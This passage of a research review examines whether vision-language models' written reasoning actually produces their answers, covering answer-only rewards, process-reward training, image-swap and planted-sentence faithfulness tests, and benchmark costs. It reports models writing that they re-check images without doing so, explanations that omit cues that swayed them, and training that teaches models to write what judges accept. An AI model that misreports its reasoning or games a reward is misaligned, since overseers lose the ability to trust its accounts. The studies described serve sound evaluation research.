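A judge's mistakes are likely to cluster on hard questions. Gemini answered 85.5% of the original questions correctly where it had identified the error, and 74.5% where it had not. The gap was similar or larger for GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro. A model is therefore a less reliable judge on questions it can't answer itself, which are often the ones researchers most want to use.

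### When matching the answer becomes the reward

Scoring only the answer also matters when developers use the score to train a model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the score is exact match, all responses with the right answer get the same reward, whether their steps are good or bad. Training then does not directly discourage bad steps that end in the right answer.

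Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way on multiple-choice spatial questions, with half of the reward for the right option and half for the right format. The trained model averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, one percentage point above the original model. In 26.1% of its responses, the reasoning contradicted the final answer, and on average 27.3% of the visual claims in its reasoning were wrong. In one case its reasoning led to "lamp", but it answered "box", which was correct.

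Barrios and Jin found that rewarding only the answer raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CRYSTAL from 39.85% before training to 44.30%, while its Match F1 fell from 0.480 to 0.429. Adding a separate reward for good steps made little difference, with accuracy at 44.92% and Match F1 at 0.426. They explain that a model can earn the reward for the answer without earning the one for steps.

Their own reward ties the two together:

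- If the answer is right, the reward is 0.65 + 0.35 × F1.
- If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0.3 × 0.35 × F1.

F1 measures how well the written steps match the reference. With an F1 of 0.6, a right answer earns a reward of 0.86 and a wrong one earns 0.063. Barrios and Jin call this reward multiplicative, but among right answers it is still a sum, and a lucky guess with no matching steps earns 0.65. Matching steps add much more to the reward when the answer is right.

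The best results came from first rewarding only format and accuracy, then switching to the combined reward. Accuracy rose to 47.52% and Match F1 to 0.633. Without the first phase, Match F1 was the same but accuracy was only 41.40%, lower than with the answer-only reward. The runs with the answer-only reward and with the separate rewards broke down numerically by step 1,500, so part of the difference may come from training stability.

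The same method raised the Match F1 of InternVL3.5-4B from 0.432 to 0.833, higher than that of any of the 20 models in the original comparison, including GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy was 45.76%, 12 points below GPT-5's. It wrote 9.49 steps per question, up from 3.75. The training references came from the same four models that had written the benchmark's references, so the model probably learned, among other things, to imitate their writing.

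A process score is as easy to optimise for as an answer score. During training, Barrios and Jin calculated F1 from the words that the model's steps shared with the reference steps, which is faster than comparing meanings but can't check a calculation. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved a problem about a circle inside a rectangle in ten steps with explicit numbers, and correctly answered 200. Afterwards it wrote six steps that named the right operations without carrying them out, and wrongly answered 100. In *SpatialChain*, fine-tuning on reference reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 78.4% to 82.2% on the benchmark's own questions but lowered it from 45.3% to 38.0% on ERQA, another spatial benchmark. After fine-tuning, every response on ERQA began with "Looking at", like the reference reasoning.

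Researchers don't agree on how to reward correct answers and good reasoning together. When Kancheti and colleagues multiplied the reward for the answer by the reward for the steps, both accuracy and reasoning got worse. Adding the rewards improved consistency but lowered accuracy. They then set minimum levels for consistency and for accurate visual claims, and gave more weight to whichever fell short. This cut the share of contradictory responses to 1.7% and slightly improved accuracy. However, the model was trained to satisfy AI judges, and similar ratings measured the improvement, so the model may partly have learned to write what a judge accepts. The written reasoning can also agree with the answer without having produced it.

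Other researchers have identified the same problem and tried different solutions. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to exploit language priors and write fluent reasoning with no basis in the image. Its method first trains the model on examples that state the visual observations and knowledge behind each answer. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reference response into single claims and rewards the model for each one it gets right. This improved benchmark results compared with rewarding only the answer.

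*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) proposes a check that needs no outside judge. The model first describes what it sees and answers the question. It then answers again from the description alone and earns an extra reward if this second answer is right. This penalises descriptions that leave out details needed to answer the question. But a model can also pass by writing the answer into its description, or by guessing it from the question, as a no-image baseline does.

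## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. A model might write that some bananas are yellow and that yellow bananas are ripe, then answer "yes". Both steps are true, but if the model would have said "yes" to almost any question of that form, they did not affect the answer. False steps can also have no effect, as when a model writes that the bananas are green but still answers "yes".

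Sousa and colleagues use the word differently, for steps that agree with the spatial facts of the scene, whether or not those steps affected the answer.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026), a study of text-only models, comes closer to the causal meaning. It defines faithfulness as a match between what the written steps present as support and what the model depends on when it writes each later step and the answer. On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, its measure of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so accuracy can't replace a test of faithfulness.

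### Why it takes an intervention

The output looks the same whether the two sentences about bananas led to "yes" or merely accompany it, so reading them more carefully doesn't show which happened. Asadi and colleagues found that models can also write convincing observations about pictures they never received.

A vision-language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the question, the image and everything the model has written so far. To test whether the written steps produced the answer, researchers can stop the model just before it answers and replace either the image or the written steps, keeping everything else the same.

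- In an image swap, the text stays and a new image replaces the old one, chosen so that the right answer is different. If the answer changes to suit the new image, the model was still using the image when it answered. If not, the text has probably settled the matter.
- In a text edit, the image stays and the researcher alters a fact in the written steps. If the answer changes to match, the steps influence it. If not, the model either ignored the steps or checked them against the image.

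An answer that depends directly on only the written steps may still depend indirectly on the image, because the model may have used the image to write those steps. Swapping the image after the model writes the steps tests only whether it uses the image again to produce the answer.

### Swapping the image under a fixed text

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested 15 open models and six closed ones, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, by swapping images. The main test uses 200 computer-drawn scenes of two overlapping shapes. Each has a twin in which the other shape is in front, and the questions ask which shape is in front or behind. The models either answered directly or wrote a short chain of thought first. Zhang then removed the concluding sentence from each model's chain of thought, kept the rest fixed, and recorded the model's answer with the original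 image and again with the twin.

The image effect is the percentage of original scenes for which a model gives the correct answer, minus the percentage of their twins for which it gives that same answer. A model that says "yes" to 85% of the originals where "yes" is right, and to 20% of their twins, has an image effect of 65 points. A score of 100 means the answer always follows the image, and 0 means the image makes no difference.

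| Open model | Image effect when answering directly | Image effect with its own text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 |

Across the seven small models in the main comparison, the effect with fixed text was only 2.0–8.9 points. This small effect tells us little about Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because that model hardly used the overlap even when answering directly and mostly named the lower shape as the closer one. The last three rows are more informative, because those models could read the image but stopped doing so once they had written about it.

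The near-zero figure for Qwen3-VL-32B is partly an artefact, because some concluding clauses in the middle of sentences had not been removed. When Zhang removed those too, the effect rose to 24.2 points, still far below 92.8. The pattern also holds for photographs. Mirroring 151 photographs, which reverses left and right, moved the seven small models' direct answers by 69.6 points on average, but their answers by only 3.4 points when their text stayed fixed. The models had written a false left-right statement in 125 cases, and access to the image never led to a correction.

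A model that has read the image correctly and written down what it saw has no obvious need to look again, and Zhang accepts that a coherent reasoner should follow its own text. But following the text can lead to errors when the text is wrong. On three sets of drawn scenes, the small models got 3,014 questions right when answering directly but wrong after writing a chain of thought. In 57% of these, the last statement about the shapes was false. In another 24%, it was true and the model still chose the wrong option. Models made this second mistake mostly when the question reversed the statement, for example "Is K behind F?" after writing that F is in front of K. They got 29.5% of such questions wrong, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated the statement.

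Editing the text a model writes gives more direct evidence that the text drives its answer. Zhang replaced the first statement Qwen3-VL-32B wrote about the shapes and let the model continue. The model answered 99.2% of the questions correctly after a true statement and 17.6% after a false one.

The written statements were nevertheless a poor guide to the information inside the models. In three small models, a simple classifier could recover the true order of the shapes from the internal activations with 88–93% accuracy, even as the model was writing the wrong order. The model would still base its answer on the written order.

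### Promises to look again

Models often write that they will re-examine the picture. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 800 pairs of images from four mathematical and academic benchmarks. To make each pair, people edited an original with an image generator so that it looked much the same but had a different answer. A model reasoned about one image, and the researchers then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in the other image and let the model continue.

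All 15 open models scored lower than when they saw the second image from the start. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. Models trained to write long reasoning usually fell further than their ordinary versions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the reasoning version fell 48.3 points and the ordinary version fell 17.9. The added sentence was not the main cause, since two models did no better when Shi and colleagues swapped the image after the model itself had written something like "wait".

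When a model wrote that it was checking the image, the statement was usually false, or at least the check had no effect. The models could look again when a user asked them to. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user's message, rather than the model's own text, told it to re-examine the image. Images don't change partway through a question in ordinary use, so the drop in accuracy is not an error rate users would see. But a model that writes that it is checking without looking again would also leave a first misreading uncorrected.

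### Closed models that did re-check

Zhang could not insert text directly into the closed models' output, so Zhang gave each model its earlier reply, without the conclusion, as the previous turn of a conversation and then asked for the answer letter only. The table shows the results on a harder set of overlapping shapes. Hidden reasoning means steps a model works through without showing them to the user.

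| Closed model | Hidden reasoning at the final question | Image effect when answering directly | Image effect with its own text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | not reported | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | on nearly all questions | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on all questions with a swapped image | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | switched off | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | switched off, with a few exceptions | 18.0 | 4.1 |
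| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | switched off | 14.0 | 2.7 |

Three models followed the new image as if they had written nothing, and three stayed with their text. The last two rows look inconclusive because those models barely read the harder images. But on an easier set, the image effect for both was about 76 points when they answered directly and 11–13 points when their text was fixed.

Zhang points out that the three models that stayed with their text are the ones that ran with reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from the setting and not the models. GPT-6-Astra skipped hidden reasoning on 59 of the easier pairs and still followed the image every time, which suggests that it doesn't always need the extra steps. But the model chose when to skip them, and on the five harder pairs where it did, it gave the same answer for both images.

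Re-checking doesn't necessarily correct mistakes either. On 17 of the harder questions, Claude Opus 5.5's own text was false for the original image. Its image effect on these questions was −52.9 points, meaning it gave the original image's correct answer more often after the swap than before. It apparently responded to the new image but misread both images.

### One false sentence in the reasoning

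In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) left the image unchanged, placed a single sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open models, and let each model continue. The sentence might be a false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom's walls. In a control condition, it was a content-free remark about examining the image carefully. The 3,000 test items are divided equally among photographs of natural scenes, charts, and mathematics problems turned into images. Each model's results cover only the items it answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one.

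| Type of image | Right after the content-free sentence | Right after the false sentence | Gave the answer that the false sentence implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

The content-free sentence did little harm, so the drop comes from the content of the false sentence. Models recovered on only 47.5% of the natural-scene items that they had answered with a probability above 0.99 on their own, so uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the drop. Plausibility probably matters, because a false number in a chart or an equation conflicts with other printed numbers, whereas blue walls are as likely as green ones. Recovery on natural scenes also varied widely between models, from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

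When Lyu and colleagues replaced the natural-scene image with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%. Models can evidently catch a false statement in their own reasoning, but they do so much more often when the contrary evidence is text.

In more than half of the recoveries, the model used the true fact without ever remarking on the false sentence. Someone reading such a transcript would see a false step followed by a right answer and might reasonably call the answer lucky, though the model may well have used the image. The reasoning's conclusion rarely contradicted the final answer. In 742 of 24,451 transcripts, the reasoning concluded with the false answer but the model then gave the right one, and in 22 the reverse happened.

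Someone other than the model wrote the planted sentences, and the model might not have made any claim where they were inserted. Zhang's results are a useful complement because those models wrote their own false statements and then followed them.

### Whose words the model takes them to be

Recovery also depends on where the false sentence appears. When Lyu and colleagues moved it from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on natural scenes rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%.

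Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, found a similar difference with two medical models on VQA-RAD's questions about medical scans. A helper model changed one clinical detail in the medical model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and stated which answer would follow. The researchers counted only cases where that answer differed from the medical model's own.

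When the edited text was inserted as the model's own reasoning, the answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the same text was presented as evidence in the prompt, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Using only the second method would have made it look as if LLaVA-Med's reasoning mostly had no effect on its answers, although it usually did. In the 26.5% and 38.4% of cases where the answer did not follow the inserted reasoning, the reasoning may have had no effect, or the model may have rejected the edit because it conflicted with the scan.

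When a model's answer follows edits to its written steps, Bhowal and colleagues count the answer as faithful, while Lyu and colleagues count it as a failure to check. Both are right, because if the steps always determined the answer, readers could trust them to show where it came from, but the model could never correct a mistake in them. A single "faithfulness" score therefore can't also measure whether a model's reasoning is good.

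### Rules that models state and then break

Some models state a rule and then give answers that break it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used line drawings with a controlled share of the pixels coloured in. They asked five models what share of an object must be red, for example, before it counts as red, and then asked for the object's colour. Each model chose its own threshold, so its answers could be judged only by whether they followed it.

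For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, it set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as predominantly white and answered "red". When the researchers asked it to estimate the amount of colour, its estimates were close to the true percentages, so it had not misjudged the amount. Four of the five models gave a typical colour for 15–25% of the drawings that had no colour.

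Nemitz and colleagues also tested 173 people and concluded that people follow their own rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. Overestimation probably explains only part of the human results. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings said 60% on average but began using the colour name at about 33%, and earlier research found overestimates of only 10–20%. The comparison between kinds of drawing is more convincing. People followed their rules about equally well for familiar objects and abstract shapes. With the amount of colour matched, all five models did worse on familiar objects in their typical colour, by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models' prior about an object's typical colour, such as an apple's, affected their answers but was not part of the rules they stated.

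### Cues that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can also omit whatever swayed the model. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave four open models multiple-choice questions with a cue that endorsed a wrong option, either through marks on the image or a sentence in the prompt. The cue left the original visual evidence intact.

The main comparison used 50 scenes of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues. When misleading marks were added to the image, the model chose the wrong option that the marks pointed to in 44 scenes, and 40 of its explanations did not mention the marks. It described the polygon as having the wrong colour, as if it had seen that colour. When a misleading sentence was added as well, the errors rose to 49, but all but 6 of the explanations for those errors mentioned at least one cue.

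A benchmark that rewarded models for disclosing cues would have recorded a large improvement while the answers got worse. Even then, 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned the sentence but not the marks. The comparison doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes errors, because a written hint is easier to mention and also pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. On 40 matched scenes, asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering removed the last 6 silent errors but left the total number of errors at 39.

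Despite these omissions, the text could still have produced the answer. The marks may have led the model to write "red", and writing "red" may have led it to choose red. Editing the text would reveal only the second effect, so a reader would learn which false statement the answer depended on but not what led the model to write it.

### When the text is worth reading

For most of the open models in these studies, written steps are informative even when they are false. If a model writes that the wrong shape is in front and then answers accordingly, a developer can see that it misread the overlap but reasoned consistently from it. Short-answer scoring discards this information.

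The written steps are a weaker guide to how a model reached its answer if it looks at the image again before answering. When Claude Opus 5.5 overrode its own text after a swap, it noted the correction in only 8% of its replies on the harder set and 33% on the easier one. Zhang had asked for just a letter, so the omission is understandable, but the transcript still gives reasons for one answer and then states another. The visible steps may also be a summary of hidden reasoning. In Zhang's tests, the closed models' visible steps agreed with their answers in nearly every case, but we would expect this whether the steps produced the answers or the models wrote the steps to fit them.

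### What a benchmark would need, and what it would cost

A benchmark that includes an image swap needs pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. VQA v2 has such pairs, but they are different photographs, so a model's description of one may not fit the other for reasons unrelated to the question. Edited images are better. Shi and colleagues also kept the two images at the same resolution and checked that models did about equally well on each image alone.

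An edit to the written steps must imply a specific answer, because checking only whether the answer changed would give credit to a model that answers at random. The test also needs three controls: a rewording that changes no facts, a neutral sentence of the kind Lyu and colleagues used, and the model's answer with its original text put back. Without these, researchers can't separate the effect of a false fact from the effect of any interference with the output.

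The full procedure required Bhowal and colleagues to run the tested model 13 times for each yes/no question, so the 515 such questions for LLaVA-Med took 6,695 runs, where plain accuracy takes 515. The procedure also needed other models to write the edits and judge the reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that their own measure took too much computation to use directly in training, so they optimised substitutes instead. A bare image swap takes much less computation, since the model writes its reasoning once and then gives a one-letter answer for each image, and most of the work is in making the pairs.

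Limited access to models is harder to solve with money. Inserting text into a model's reasoning generally requires an open model, which is why Shi and colleagues left closed ones out. Zhang's workaround, a second message that asks for the answer, may prompt a model to look at the image again. The workaround also depends on settings that developers control. Gemini-4-Argon rejected the lowest reasoning setting, and its service returned errors on two of the three versions of the test. A public benchmark could make the comparison fair only if developers let evaluators supply the model's earlier reasoning and set how much hidden reasoning follows it.
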